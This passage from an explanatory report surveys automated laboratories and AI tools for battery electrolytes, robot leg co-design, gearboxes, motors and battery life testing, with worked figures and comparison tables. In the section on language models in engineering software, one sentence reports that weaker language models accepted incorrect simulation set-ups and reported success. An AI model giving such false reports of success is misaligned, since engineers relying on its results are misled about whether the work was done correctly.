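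The team then filled small pouch cells by hand with six of Clio's mixtures. After a 15-minute charge, the best of these cells delivered 13 percent more charge than the best cell with the original electrolyte, and the worst delivered 5 percent more than the worst cell with the original electrolyte. The improvement carried over to real cells but was much smaller than the gain in conductivity.

BRINE, a cheaper robot at the University of Arizona, tests salts dissolved in water. In *BRINE*, Ramezani, Nandi and colleagues (2025) report 114 tests in about 10 hours with four salts, and 120 tests in about 12 hours with five. The program divided its tests between promising mixtures and less familiar ones, and found the best five-salt mixture while testing the latter. The four-salt search reached 85 percent of its final conductivity by the 13th test. The winning mixture conducted 32.1 siemens per metre,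 slightly less than the roughly 33 that the paper reports for concentrated potassium chloride alone. The robot had to include some of every salt, so it could not have tested potassium chloride alone.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous discovery-driven Argonne study inspires paradigm shift in battery research* describes a larger effort on organic flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid and are intended for the electricity grid. The researchers tested whether a better solvent could stop the charged molecules from breaking down. A robot prepared samples on plates with 384 wells, and instruments tracked the colour of each sample as the molecules decayed. The team ran more than 6,000 experiments in five months and used machine learning to characterise 540 solvents by testing a third of them. Only three solvents clearly outperformed the baseline, which is still useful to know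 because it suggests that chemists should not expect a solvent to solve the problem.

### Searches that cycle cells

A few laboratories use automated tests of whole cells to decide which electrolyte to try next. Yik, Hvarfner and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating aqueous electrolyte design with automated full-cell battery experimentation and Bayesian optimization*, combined automatic coin-cell assembly and cycling with a program that chose among mixtures of four co-solvents and two lithium salts. The electrolytes contained water, which tends to break down and release hydrogen. With the optimised electrolyte, cells returned at least 94 percent of the charge put into them in each cycle (their Coulombic efficiency). This is far below the 99.9 percent or more that a long-lived battery needs, but Coulombic efficiency is a much closer measure of battery performance than conductivity. *Data-Driven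 Electrolyte Discovery for Sustainable and Safe Aqueous Batteries* (2025) describes an extension of the system to zinc batteries.

Hong and colleagues searched a set of 720 electrolyte formulas for lithium-metal batteries, each combining salts, solvents and optional additives from a list of four salts, six solvents and three additives. They tested 128 cells in four rounds, the first of them random. Each cell had lithium on both sides, and the team cycled it until it short-circuited or its voltage rose too high. Cells lasted an average of 42 cycles in the random round, then 61, 88 and 125 in the next three.

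Each cycle took eight hours, so the average cell lasted two weeks in the first round and six weeks in the last. The four rounds required at least 15 weeks of cycling, about 90% of the experiment's duration. Cells that last longer take longer to test, so a search for longer life slows down as the cells improve, unlike a search for higher conductivity.

The team then used what the model had learned about pairs of ingredients to search 5,400 formulas that were more complex, without any new training tests. Four of the five formulas it tested lasted about 200 cycles on average. The model saved time because another round of learning would have taken more than a month. *Data-driven interfacial regulations through molecular additive screening for batteries and electrocatalysis* describes a similar search by Ma and colleagues, who found four good solvents in seven rounds.

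In *Closed-loop discovery of fluorinated electrolyte additives for high-voltage lithium-metal batteries*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used language models instead of Bayesian optimisation. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, screened a library of 24,327 fluorine-containing molecules. Graduate students reviewed the nominations, and the team bought and tested three additives. It then gave the models the results and its interpretation of them, and tested six more additives.

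With either of the two best additives, a cell kept at least 79 percent of its capacity after 80 cycles at a high voltage, compared with 11 percent without an additive. Five of the six additives in the second round preserved at least 60 percent, compared with one of the three in the first. With so few additives, a difference at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance nearly a quarter of the time. The team also did not test additives that chemists had chosen without the models, so the experiment does not show how much the models helped.

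| Work | Candidates | Tests | Time | Result | Wait for cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | Over 1,000 mixtures | 42 | 2 working days | 30–40% more conductive than the team's first choice | None in the loop |
| BRINE | Mixtures of 4 or 5 salts | 234 | About 22 hours | Better than a standard statistical plan of tests | None |
| Argonne | 540 solvents | Over 6,000 | 5 months | 3 solvents clearly better than the baseline | None |
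| ALBATROSS | No search yet | Up to 240 cells a month | About 6 days a batch | As consistent as hand-built cells | 98% |
| Hong and colleagues | 720 formulas | 128 cells | At least 15 weeks | Average life 3 times that of random picks | About 90% |
| Yin and colleagues | 24,327 molecules | 9 additives | 2 rounds | At least 79% of capacity after 80 cycles, against 11% | Up to a week for 80 cycles |

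### Three kinds of speed-up

A laboratory can run more tests a day, reach its target in fewer tests, or use less human labour per test. Reports often combine these gains, which have different effects. Needing fewer tests shortens a project most when the tests have to run one after another. Saving labour lets the same staff run more projects, but each project may take just as long.

*Autonomous optimization of nonaqueous battery electrolytes via robotic experimentation and machine learning* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Clio paper, estimates the gains from the robot and the program separately. Clio needed about a third fewer days than a graduate student for the same 40 tests, which makes it 1.5 times as fast. But the robot ran 24 hours a day and the student worked eight, so Clio was only about half as fast per hour. The program needed a third as many tests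 as a coarse grid of 125 mixtures. Multiplying the 1.5-fold and threefold gains gives 4.5, though the paper puts the overall gain at about three.

Other comparisons for the same experiment give very different factors:

| Alternative to Clio's search | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Testing all 1,000 mixtures | 30 |
| Random tests until one finds the very best mixture | 10 |
| Random tests until one comes within 1.5% of the best | 6 |
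| A person testing a tenth of the mixtures | 3 |
| Random tests until one comes within 5% of the best | Little or none |

The comparisons with random tests come from simulations. Random testing does well at first because many mixtures conduct almost equally well. After 40 tests, it would have found a mixture only about 2.5 percent less conductive than Clio's. Clio could therefore count as ten times as fast or no faster, depending on how much the last few percent of conductivity matter.

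An expert would have been a stronger baseline than any of these. The team's original electrolyte had a conductivity of 9.8 mS/cm. Replacing one common solvent, ethyl methyl carbonate, with the same proportion of the less viscous dimethyl carbonate raised this to 12.4 mS/cm. The best mixture in the same table reached 12.8 mS/cm, so a chemist who tried only that substitution would have achieved most of the gain.

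Hong and colleagues say that their search used 4.4 percent of the resources of exhaustive testing, which implies a 23-fold saving, but their exhaustive search would test every formula five times. With one test per formula, the saving falls to about 4.5-fold. A comparison with random picks gives a similar figure, because 41 percent of the cells in the last round lasted more than 100 cycles, against 10 percent in the random round. The random picks included combinations that battery chemists already knew were poor for lithium metal.

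Argonne estimates that its 6,000 experiments would have taken five to eight years by traditional methods, which makes the robot 12 to 19 times as fast. Some of that advantage, like some of the A-Lab's hundredfold speedup, probably comes from handling many samples at once, because 6,000 samples fill only 16 of the robot's plates.

### Quick tests that miss the target

Conductivity is quick to measure, but it does not determine how long a battery lasts. The BRINE team included a compound that other researchers use to make zinc deposit evenly, which helps prevent short circuits. The program reduced it to a trace because it did not improve conductivity. The team behind Clio did not aim for long life in its electrolytes, and some of its test cells failed within five fast charges.

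More elaborate measurements can mislead too. Yin and colleagues measured the Coulombic efficiency of lithium plating onto copper, a standard test for lithium-metal electrolytes. Across the nine additives, its rank correlation with the capacity full cells kept after 80 cycles was only 0.50. Low unwanted current at high voltage correlated more strongly with retained capacity, at 0.83. One additive improved the efficiency, but full cells containing it faded. Another didn't improve the efficiency, but full cells cycled well with higher concentrations of it. Hong and colleagues also found that good results in their cells with lithium on both sides didn't reliably carry over to full cells. When they put eight of the top-ranked electrolytes into full cells, the average capacity fell to 58 percent within 100 cycles. One more round of learning, this time from full cells, raised the figure to 84 percent.

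A loop can reduce this problem by combining several measurements. *A Self-Driving Laboratory Framework for Aqueous Battery Interphases* (Shayesteh, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in Toronto that measures the efficiency and electrical resistance of zinc cells and images the electrode surface with a microscope. Quick tests can at least rule out bad candidates, so fewer cells occupy the slow channels. A reliable way to predict cell life from the first few cycles would help more.

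### Variation between cells and between sizes

Supposedly identical coin cells differ slightly in how their parts line up and how much electrolyte they hold. After 50 cycles, the capacities of 40 cells built by the robot ALBATROSS had a standard deviation of 1.2 percent, almost the same as the 1.1 percent for cells built by a researcher. It saved labour but didn't make the data more precise.

The lifetimes of lithium-metal cells vary much more than their early capacities. If the lifetimes of identical cells have a standard deviation of 25 percent, for example, a laboratory needs about eight cells of each kind to detect a 25 percent improvement with reasonable confidence, and about 50 to detect a 10 percent improvement. Detecting small gains in cycle life can therefore take up many test channels. Hong and colleagues retested their five best formulas with five cells each. Yin and colleagues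 built three cells for each condition but reported only one representative cell, so small differences between their additives are hard to judge.

Coin cells also tolerate degradation much better than commercial cells. Yin and colleagues' coin cells had lithium foil more than 20 times as thick as the foil in their pouch cells, and almost 30 times as much electrolyte per unit of capacity. Reserves like these hide the loss of lithium and electrolyte. Without additives, the coin cell failed after about 65 cycles, but the pouch cell had almost no capacity left after 10, even though the team charged it to a slightly lower voltage.

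The two best additives from the coin-cell tests still worked in the pouch cells, which is encouraging for the search. The pouch cells kept 93 and 95 percent of their capacity after 26 cycles. But if the better cell kept fading at the same rate, it would reach 80 percent after about 100 cycles, or about a month for a robot that charges three times a day.

### Breakdowns and preparation

Automated laboratories still need people. When a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container stops work at the A-Lab, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem remotely, according to Scientific American. ALBATROSS assembled 85 of 87 cells successfully. At that rate, about two-thirds of its 48-cell batches would contain at least one failure, though one failed cell would not necessarily stop the others. Someone also has to load the 336 parts for each batch. BRINE can run for about two days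 before evaporation starts to change its stock solutions.

Preparing a new experiment can take longer than running it. AZoM's *Open Source AutoLabs Tool Speeds Battery Science Innovation at PNNL* (2026) reports that a robot at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory lets researchers run 5 to 10 times as many experiments as would be practical by hand. But a scientist and an engineer may spend weeks working out the robot's instructions for a new experiment. The laboratory has built AutoLabs, a group of AI agents that translates a scientist's request into those instructions. If it works reliably, it could save more time than a faster robot arm, especially in short projects without long cycling tests.

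### Electrodes

Automated work on electrodes is harder, and none of these searches included it. Lee, Hong, Yin and their colleagues bought their cathodes ready-made, and the pouch cells for Clio's electrolytes arrived with the electrodes already inside.

Manufacturers normally make an electrode by mixing an active powder with carbon and a binder in a solvent, spreading the paste on metal foil, drying it and pressing it between rollers. The paste has to be uniform, and drying it too quickly can crack the coating or leave the binder near the surface. Pressing the coating harder fits more energy into the same space but narrows the pores that the ions travel through. In a dry electrode, a stringy binder holds the powder together as a film, so the factory needs no solvent or drying oven. The hard part is making a film that is even, strong and well attached to the foil.

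Chemists can also vary the particles' size, shape and coating. Size and shape affect how tightly the particles pack, and smaller particles charge faster but expose more surface to damaging reactions. An oxide coating a few nanometres thick can protect them, but too thick a coating slows the ions. Each change in the particles may also require a different amount of binder or roller pressure.

Bayesian optimisation can handle these settings just as it does recipes. Five settings with five levels each give 3,125 combinations, too many to try one by one. Thickness, adhesion and electrical resistance take only minutes to measure, so a loop could quickly find settings that give a uniform coating. But powders clog equipment and thick pastes are hard to rinse away, so each test takes longer than a test of a liquid. Measuring the effect on battery life still takes as long as it does for an electrolyte.

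The best settings also depend on the machine. A drying temperature that suits a hand-sized strip may not work on a line where the foil moves through a long oven at high speed. Some optimisation therefore has to happen on production equipment, where experiments are expensive. At 50 metres a minute, a ten-minute trial uses 500 metres of foil, so a program that halves the number of trials could save a lot of material as well as time.

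## Designing robot bodies, motors and gears by computer

A better-shaped part can reach robots sooner than a better material, because it avoids most of the years of testing that a new material needs. An engineer can calculate how a new bracket will behave, print it overnight and measure it the next day.

Engineers can also get large gains by combining known parts well. *RAIBO2* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-legged robot that completed a marathon on one charge, in 4 hours and 20 minutes, using 1,280 watt-hours. The team calculates that the robot could travel 67 km on its largest battery, about three times as far per watt-hour as comparable robots. This comparison is somewhat generous, since few of the other robots were built for range. Replacing 250 Wh/kg cells with the same weight of 400 Wh/kg cells, however, would multiply a robot's range by only 1.6. Most of the hardware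 ideas, such as light legs and single-stage gears, were already known, and the team added low-loss motor electronics and a gait trained by reinforcement learning.

### Removing material and proposing shapes

Topology optimisation starts with a solid block that fills the space available for a part. The engineer marks where the part attaches and where the loads act, and the program divides the block into thousands of small cells. A finite-element simulation calculates the stress in each cell. The program removes material where the stress is low, simulates the part again, and repeats this until the part reaches its target weight.

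Most programs do this gradually, by giving each cell a density between 0 and 1. A common rule makes a cell's stiffness proportional to the cube of its density, so a half-dense cell has half the weight of a solid one but only an eighth of the stiffness. Because half-dense cells add so little stiffness for their weight, the design settles into regions that are either solid or empty.

An optimiser could save a lot of weight in a part that starts out solid. When a rod bends, the material near its centre carries little stress. A tube whose inner diameter is 80 percent of its outer diameter has 59 percent of the bending stiffness of a solid rod of the same outer diameter, at 36 percent of the weight. But engineers have long known this, and an optimiser can remove much less from a robot limb that is already a thin tube.

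Generative models create whole shapes instead of trimming an existing one. A diffusion model, for example, learns to turn random noise into shapes like those in its training data, and a simulator then scores the results. *Transformer Transformer* (2026) presents a model that generates a robot body for a given motion. In simulation, it found better designs for fixed robots and two-armed mobile robots than a standard evolutionary search did, and found them faster. But its designs stay close to its training data, so a new kind of body would require new data.

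### Why the parts of a leg have to change together

A 60 kg humanoid standing on one bent leg, with its knee 10 cm in front of its centre of mass, needs about 59 newton metres of torque at that knee. If the designer makes the thigh and shin 20 percent longer and keeps the same joint angles, each stride becomes 20 percent longer, but the knee needs 71 newton metres and the same motor would produce 44 percent more heat. A motor that was 20 percent longer could supply the torque without running hotter, but the robot would have to carry about 20 percent more motor weight.

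A higher gear ratio would also reduce motor heat, but it would increase the rotor inertia at the joint, so the leg would take more energy to swing and hit the ground harder. Hwangbo and colleagues identify this trade-off between motor heat and foot impacts as a major difficulty in making legged robots efficient.

A simple model shows what happens when two designers work separately. Suppose that the original robot loses 60 joules per metre as motor heat and 20 in swinging its legs and hitting the ground. If L is the leg length and N the gear ratio, both relative to the original, the loss per metre at a fixed walking speed is

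60 L²/N² + 20 N²/L³

The first term follows from the motor's torque. In the second term, the rotor's inertia grows as N², while a longer leg turns more slowly and takes fewer steps. The model leaves out the weight of the links and motors.

| Design | Leg length | Gear ratio | Loss (J per metre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Best leg for the original gears | 0.87 | 1 | 76 |
| Best gears for the original leg | 1 | 1.32 | 69 |
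| Those two changes combined | 0.87 | 1.32 | 79 |
| Longer leg, original gears | 1.2 | 1 | 98 |
| Longer leg, gears to suit | 1.2 | 1.65 | 63 |

Each designer finds an improvement, but together the two improvements save almost nothing. The best robot in the table has a longer leg, which the leg designer would have rejected because that leg is much worse with the original gears.

### Co-design

Co-design treats the body and its controller as one problem. If d describes the body, such as its link lengths and springs, and c describes the controller, the program looks for

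the d and c that minimise J(d, c), subject to mass(d) ≤ M, stress(d, c) ≤ S, and d being a body that a workshop can make

Here M and S are the largest mass and stress allowed, and J is the quantity to minimise, such as the energy used per metre. The search takes a lot of computing time because each body needs a controller that suits it. If training a controller takes an hour, comparing 1,000 bodies takes 1,000 hours.

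*Learning Purposeful Co-designs of Bio-inspired Quadrupedal Robots* (Boekel, Ding and Della Santina, 2026) avoids most of this work by training a single controller that receives the body's measurements as an input. Training on thousands of simulated robots with different bodies took between 15 minutes and 2 hours on a desktop graphics card. The team then used Bayesian optimisation to choose three link lengths and two spring settings for a real robot called Dogger, whose legs they can reprint in plastic.

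The team measured the energy used by the whole robot, including its electronics. Compared with medium-length legs and disconnected springs, one optimised design used 18.6 percent less energy per metre on an inspection route, and another used 35.7 percent less while carrying a 2 kg load. On the inspection route, the electronics used about half the energy and did not change, so the energy used by the legs alone fell by more than a third.

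Changing parts together also helped in simulations of the inspection route. Optimising the link lengths alone saved 1.1 percent and optimising the springs alone saved 7.3 percent, but optimising both saved 12.6 percent, more than the sum of the two. For carrying a load, optimising the link lengths saved 24.0 percent, optimising the springs saved 16.3 percent and optimising both saved 34.0 percent, less than the sum because the savings overlapped.

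For the load, the search produced a design with the longest thigh and foot and the shortest shank allowed. Those limits came from the space inside and between the legs, so a better search would not have helped much, but a redesigned frame might have. The result also depends on the controller. A different method, which optimised a simpler controller along with the body, produced another design for the inspection route that used 4 percent less energy in simulation.

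### Robots with computed shapes

Earlier work showed how quickly a program can design a robot body if it has enough freedom to change the design. *Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that started with a random block of simulated soft material containing 64 holes and 64 patches of muscle. The simulator could calculate how a small change to each hole or muscle would affect the robot's speed, so the program improved all of them at once. After ten simulations, which took less than 30 seconds on a laptop, the block had legs and moved at half its body length per second.

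The team built this design in silicone, and it moved significantly faster than an unoptimised one. Building it took far longer than designing it. The team printed moulds, cast two halves, glued them together and supplied compressed air from outside. They also dusted the robot and the ground with cornstarch to match the simulator's friction, and placed rails on either side to keep the robot straight. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) explains that the method is hard to apply to ordinary robots because their motors, batteries and gears come as whole units that a program can't adjust little by little.

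In *Generative-AI-Driven Jumping Robot Design Using Diffusion Models*, a later project at MIT, Kim, Wang and Rus used a diffusion model to reshape the links of a small jumping robot that people had already designed. A simulator tested 500 samples per round, and the team retrained the model's input on the best 12. The printed robot jumped 0.55 m on average, compared with 0.39 m for the original, a gain of 41 percent.

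An optimised foot raised the number of safe landings for the robot with the new links from 1 in 25 to 22 in 25, but the foot was heavier. With both changes, the robot jumped 0.42 m, only 8 percent higher than the original. The motor sat beside the robot and pulled it through a cable, so the robot did not have to lift the weight of a motor or battery.

### Motors and gearboxes

Computers can search the full range of ordinary gearbox designs without AI. *COMPAct* (Singh, Kapa and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries every allowed combination of tooth counts, tooth sizes and planet gears for a given motor. It picks the combination that minimises a weighted sum of the actuator's mass, width and energy losses, then updates a CAD (computer-aided design) model ready for printing. The search takes less than five seconds for most gearbox types and a few minutes for the slowest, so a cleverer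 algorithm could save almost no time.

The printed gearboxes were much less efficient than predicted. The program predicted 96 percent efficiency for a 7.2:1 gearbox, but the team measured 60 to 80 percent. For a 14:1 gearbox, it predicted 93.8 percent and the team measured about 60 percent. The team blames the printer, which could not reproduce the teeth accurately. The 14:1 gearbox also had 2.6 degrees of play, enough to let a hand half a metre from the gearbox move by 23 mm. Precisely cut metal gears should come much closer to the predictions. An earlier paper from the group, *Comparison between External and Internal Single Stage Planetary gearbox actuators*, describes its program's output as a preliminary design that a person refines for manufacture.

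In motor design, topology optimisation assigns iron, magnet, copper or air to each cell of the model. A design optimised only for torque can overheat. *Multi-material topology optimization of electric machines under maximum temperature and stress constraints* (2025) reports a simulated design that produced 858 newton metres but reached 198 °C, too hot for most winding insulation. *The CREATOR Project* (2026) adds limits on temperature, mechanical stress and loss of magnetisation, and still gets 15 percent more torque than a conventional design. The result is promising, but it comes from a two-dimensional simulation, which leaves out a real motor's end windings, magnetic leakage at the ends and manufacturing errors.

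### Laboratories that print and crush

Simulation is least reliable for parts that buckle, tear and fold onto themselves, such as a bumper that protects a falling robot. An automated laboratory at Boston University tests such structures directly. *Autonomous Discovery of Tough Structures* (2023) describes the lab's five 3D printers, arranged around a robot arm that carries each finished part to a scale and then to a machine that crushes it.

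Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, used it to optimise plastic shells described by 11 measurements. They tried to maximise the energy a shell absorbs before the stress passes a safe level, as a percentage of what it would absorb if the stress stayed at that level until the shell was completely flat. Earlier printed structures typically scored below 50 percent, and balsa wood, the best material known, scored 71.8 percent.

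The laboratory ran 25,387 experiments at about 50 a day, and 13,250 of them gave valid data. The best shell scored 75.2 percent, but repeated tests of the same design averaged 73.1 percent, because the highest of thousands of scores is partly luck. Another design averaged 73.3 percent. Both averages still beat balsa, but by less than the 75.2 percent score did.

People contributed a lot to this search. The best score rose from 45 to 55 percent when the team gave the program more information about why shells failed. It rose from 60 to 68 percent after the team began cooling parts before removing them from the printer, so that the arm did not bend them. According to Stanton, in *Reimagining the Future of Materials Discovery*, a later project with outside researchers raised a different measure, the energy absorbed per gram, from 26 to 55 joules.

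The highest-scoring shells are made of a stiff plastic that stays crushed, so a robot would need a new bumper after every fall. The best rubbery shell scored only 53 percent but recovered about 99 percent of its height, so it may well be the better choice for a robot that falls often.

At 50 tests a day, each printer makes about ten parts, or one every 2.4 hours. This laboratory could test much faster by buying more printers, until the arm and the crushing machine became the bottleneck, whereas a battery laboratory has to wait for its batteries to age.

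### Language models in engineering software

Language models can now do much of the work of setting up a simulation and analysing its results. According to *VFEAgent* (2026), agents can draw a part, divide it into cells, simulate it and analyse the results in one sequence, although they have struggled to read engineering drawings. *A Multi-Agent System for Motor Design Optimization via an FEA-AI Hybrid Approach* (2026) describes agents that let an engineer specify a motor in ordinary language. A fast neural network evaluates most designs, and the agents run a full simulation only where the network's predictions are uncertain.

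The strongest result so far is for a medical part. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to reduce the strain in a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. The model could change about 1,650 values in the CAD design and run 15 simulations of about two hours each. It reduced the strain by 32 percent, for $19 in model fees. Tosca, an industrial optimiser, achieved about 10 percent with the same number of simulations. Tosca makes small adjustments to a surface, while the model first tried different proportions and then refined the details. Tosca also improved a design that the model had already changed, so the two approaches can be combined.

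The team also tested one of the agent's earlier designs in a more detailed simulation that the agent had never used. The design's advantage in strain fell from 25 to 14 percent. For problems with only a few values to change, a good conventional optimiser did about as well as the agent. Nobody has yet built and tested the stent. Robots contain similar parts, such as the thin cup that flexes in a strain wave gear, so the method could plausibly help there.

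A person still had to set up the stent simulation, because weaker language models accepted incorrect set-ups and reported success. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026), language models designed 15 quadcopters from start to finish, but 13 could not be fully evaluated because component data was missing. The language models did much better when they helped to write an explicit mathematical model, which an optimiser then solved. In a second task, designing a line-following robot, the resulting designs beat 22 of 29 feasible designs from an expert's model, judged by the criteria of the mathematical model that the language models had helped to write.

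Manufacturing details also remain difficult. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (May 2026) found that language models could not produce drawings with the tolerances engineers need. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes a system that turns a picture into a simulated robot with working joints, but a person designs the screw holes and fastenings.

### How computed designs fail

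| Design | Compared with | Simulated result | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping robot's links (Kim and colleagues) | The team's original robot | 61% higher | 41% higher |
| Dogger, inspection (Boekel and colleagues) | Medium legs, no springs | 12.6% less energy | 18.6% less energy |
| Dogger, 2 kg load | Medium legs, no springs | 34.0% less energy | 35.7% less energy |
| 7.2:1 gearbox (Singh and colleagues) | No other gearbox | 96% efficient | 60–80% efficient |
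| Motor (*The CREATOR Project*) | Conventional motor | 15% more torque | Simulation only |
| Stent (Starostina and colleagues) | Original stent | 32% less strain | Simulation only |

An optimiser tends to find designs that benefit from its simulator's errors. If 500 designs are equally good and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percent, the best-looking design will seem about 15 percent better than average. A longer search increases this overestimate. Simulators can also be wrong about every design at once. The MIT robots jumped only about half as high as they did in simulation, but the simulator still ranked the designs correctly, and a correct ranking is often all that is needed to choose between them.

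Simulators are more accurate when only geometry matters. *Make it Walk* (2026) describes LEGO walkers whose legs followed their computed paths closely on video. Friction, impacts and gear losses are harder to predict.

A good shape may also be expensive to make. A casting has to come out of its mould, a milling cutter has to reach every surface, and neither process can easily make the branching, hollow shapes that topology optimisation favours. Engineers can add these limits to the search, but this usually makes the part somewhat heavier. Motor cores are easier to make, because factories stamp them from thin steel sheets and can cut a complicated outline as quickly as a simple one. Unusually shaped magnets are more difficult, because manufacturers have to grind them from a brittle material.

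Fatigue is easy to leave out because it does not affect a part's first test. Removing lightly loaded material leaves more of the part stressed near its limit. In many metals, the number of load cycles before failure falls steeply as stress rises. If that number falls with the eighth power of stress, a part under 20 percent more stress lasts less than a quarter as long. Singh and colleagues left endurance tests of their gearboxes for later.

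Finally, a design optimised for one task can do worse at others. Dogger's load-carrying body saved 13.5 percent on the inspection route, while the body designed for that route saved 18.6 percent. The difference is modest, but both tests were on flat ground. A household robot also has to climb stairs, kneel and survive falls, and a body optimised for efficient walking might do these badly.

### Waiting for prototypes

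Once the software can produce a design in hours, making the part takes most of the time. A plastic print takes hours, but a machined metal gear often takes weeks to arrive from a supplier, and a die for casting a housing can take months. Snapp and colleagues note that making candidate structures is often the slowest step in designing them, so researchers commonly build only a few to check their calculations.

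Suppose a team spends two weeks designing each version of a joint and four weeks obtaining and testing a metal prototype. Three versions take 18 weeks. Instant design would reduce that to 12 weeks, and so would a simulation reliable enough to make one version unnecessary. The team would then still have to order the casting die, and a later change to the shape could mean remaking it.

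## Life testing and qualification

A joint or battery that works well at first may still be unfit for sale, because buyers need to know how long it will last and how it will fail. Testing this directly takes as long as the part's life, or some fraction of it. AI can shorten testing when it can predict the outcome from early data. Such predictions now work fairly well for lithium-ion cells similar to ones that laboratories have already worn out.

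### Cycle tests and calendar tests

A battery that takes an hour to charge, an hour to discharge and half an hour to rest completes a cycle in 2.5 hours, so a test of 1,000 cycles takes 104 days. A robot that charges three times a day would take 11 months to complete as many cycles, about three times as long. Higher currents would shorten the test, but they also heat the cell and change how it wears.

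Batteries also lose capacity on the shelf, because the electrolyte slowly reacts with the electrodes. This calendar ageing matters for a rescue robot or a military reserve that spends most of its life in storage, but hardly at all for a robot that works around the clock and wears out its battery within a year or two. BEST Magazine reports that the AI company SandboxAQ and a US Army research centre have alternately stored and cycled several kinds of lithium-ion cell, following the Army's shelf-life standards, to collect data for predicting battery health.

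To speed up calendar ageing, laboratories store cells in hot chambers. The Arrhenius equation gives the acceleration factor, which is the number of days of normal ageing that one day in the chamber represents:

exp[(Ea/k)(1/Tuse − 1/Ttest)]

Tuse and Ttest are the temperatures in kelvin, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. Ea is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the rate of the ageing reaction depends on temperature. If Ea is 0.5 eV, testing at 45 °C a battery that will be used at 25 °C gives an acceleration factor of 3.4, so reproducing ten years of ageing still takes about three years.

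| Activation energy (eV) | Factor at 45 °C | Time to simulate ten years | Factor at 60 °C | Time to simulate ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 4.8 years | 3.4 | 2.9 years |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 3.8 years | 5.1 | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 years | 7.7 | 1.3 years |

The figure of 0.5 eV is slightly high. *Time and Temperature Dependent Aging Mechanisms in Commercial Lithium-Ion Cells* (Ayari, Wan and colleagues, 2026) cites values between 0.29 and 0.48 eV for calendar ageing.

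*A decade of insights* (Lam, Cui and colleagues, 2025) compared such calculations with the actual aging of 232 commercial cells stored for up to 13 years. For one Panasonic cell type, the results at 45 and 60 °C implied that cells kept at 24 °C would fall to 90 percent of their capacity after 128 weeks. They took 231 weeks, nearly two years longer.

Storing cells at room temperature and extrapolating from the early trend worked little better. Lam and colleagues needed almost five years of data to predict the lives of 90 percent of the cells to within half a year this way. They also found that cells of similar chemistry from the same manufacturer could respond quite differently to heat, so results for an old cell may not apply to its replacement.

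Shorter tests may be enough for a particular cell. Chahbaz, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated impedance-based aging modeling for NCA/Gr-SiOx batteries*, fitted an ageing model to tests on more than 50 cells of one commercial type. Its predictions of capacity loss under realistic driving were within 1 percent of measurements, and 90 days of ageing data seemed to be enough to fit it. But the model's equations have to suit the cell, and 90 days of data can't reveal damage that starts only after several years.

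### When harsher tests mislead

The Arrhenius equation applies only if heat speeds up the same reaction that ages the battery in normal use. In lithium-ion cells, different reactions dominate at different temperatures. When a cold cell charges, lithium can plate onto the anode as metal instead of entering the graphite. Heat reduces this plating but speeds up the growth of films on the anode. *Temperature dependent ageing mechanisms in Lithium-ion batteries* (2014) found that plating dominated below 25 °C, while film growth and cathode damage dominated above it.

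The temperature at which this change happens also shifts as a cell ages. Ayari and colleagues cycled 33 commercial cells at temperatures from −10 to 45 °C. When they charged the cells at 0.5C, a rate that would fill them in about two hours, new cells aged most slowly at 15 °C, but cells that had lost about a tenth of their capacity aged most slowly at 30 °C. At 0.85C, the partly worn cells aged more slowly the hotter they were, up to 45 °C. A hot test of a fast-charging robot battery could therefore age it more slowly than normal use would, and so overestimate its life.

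Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, has been running one of the longest public tests of battery cells. *Update on an Eight-Year Performance, Materials, and Safety Study* (Wittman, Upadhya and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55 of the 96 cells are still cycling. Two common chemistries, lithium iron phosphate and a nickel-rich type, responded to temperature in opposite ways. Wittman and colleagues warn that life predictions from accelerated tests and machine learning "do not extrapolate to new degradation modes". For example, a model trained only on cells that aged through film growth has no data on plating.

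Standard tests can also be too harsh. Laboratories usually discharge cells at a constant current, whereas a car or a robot draws current in bursts. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime* found that cells lasted substantially longer under realistic driving loads, and Tech Brew (2024) reports a gain of up to 38 percent. Robots may well benefit too, though a walking robot's bursts differ from a car's.

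### How many parts to test

If each part has a probability R of surviving a test, the probability that n parts all survive is Rⁿ. To show with confidence C that the reliability is at least R, a laboratory therefore has to test

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

parts without a failure. For 99 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence, n is about 229. If one part fails, the laboratory needs about 390 parts with no further failures to support the same claim.

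A robot has many joints, so each one must meet a much stricter reliability requirement. If each of the 28 actuators in the body of Tesla's Optimus had a 99 percent chance of lasting through the warranty, about a quarter of the robots would have at least one failure. For 99 percent of robots to have no joint failures, each joint would need a reliability of 99.96 percent, and the maker would have to test about 6,400 joints to demonstrate it. Makers usually rely instead on experience with similar parts and on generous safety margins.

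A laboratory can reach these numbers, or compare more designs, without taking longer if it tests parts in parallel. A laboratory with 229 test channels can finish its 1,000-cycle test in 104 days, while one with 23 channels would need almost three years. Adding channels beyond 229 would not shorten the test.

Engineers can sometimes make up for a shorter test by testing more parts. If a test lasting the full required life needs n parts, a test lasting m times that life needs roughly n divided by m^β, where β describes how steeply the risk of failure rises with age. With β = 2, a test lasting half the required life needs four times as many parts, or about 916, and one lasting a tenth of it needs about 23,000. Engineers must also know β in advance, which is difficult for a new material because nobody has yet seen it wear out.

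### Predicting battery life from the first cycles

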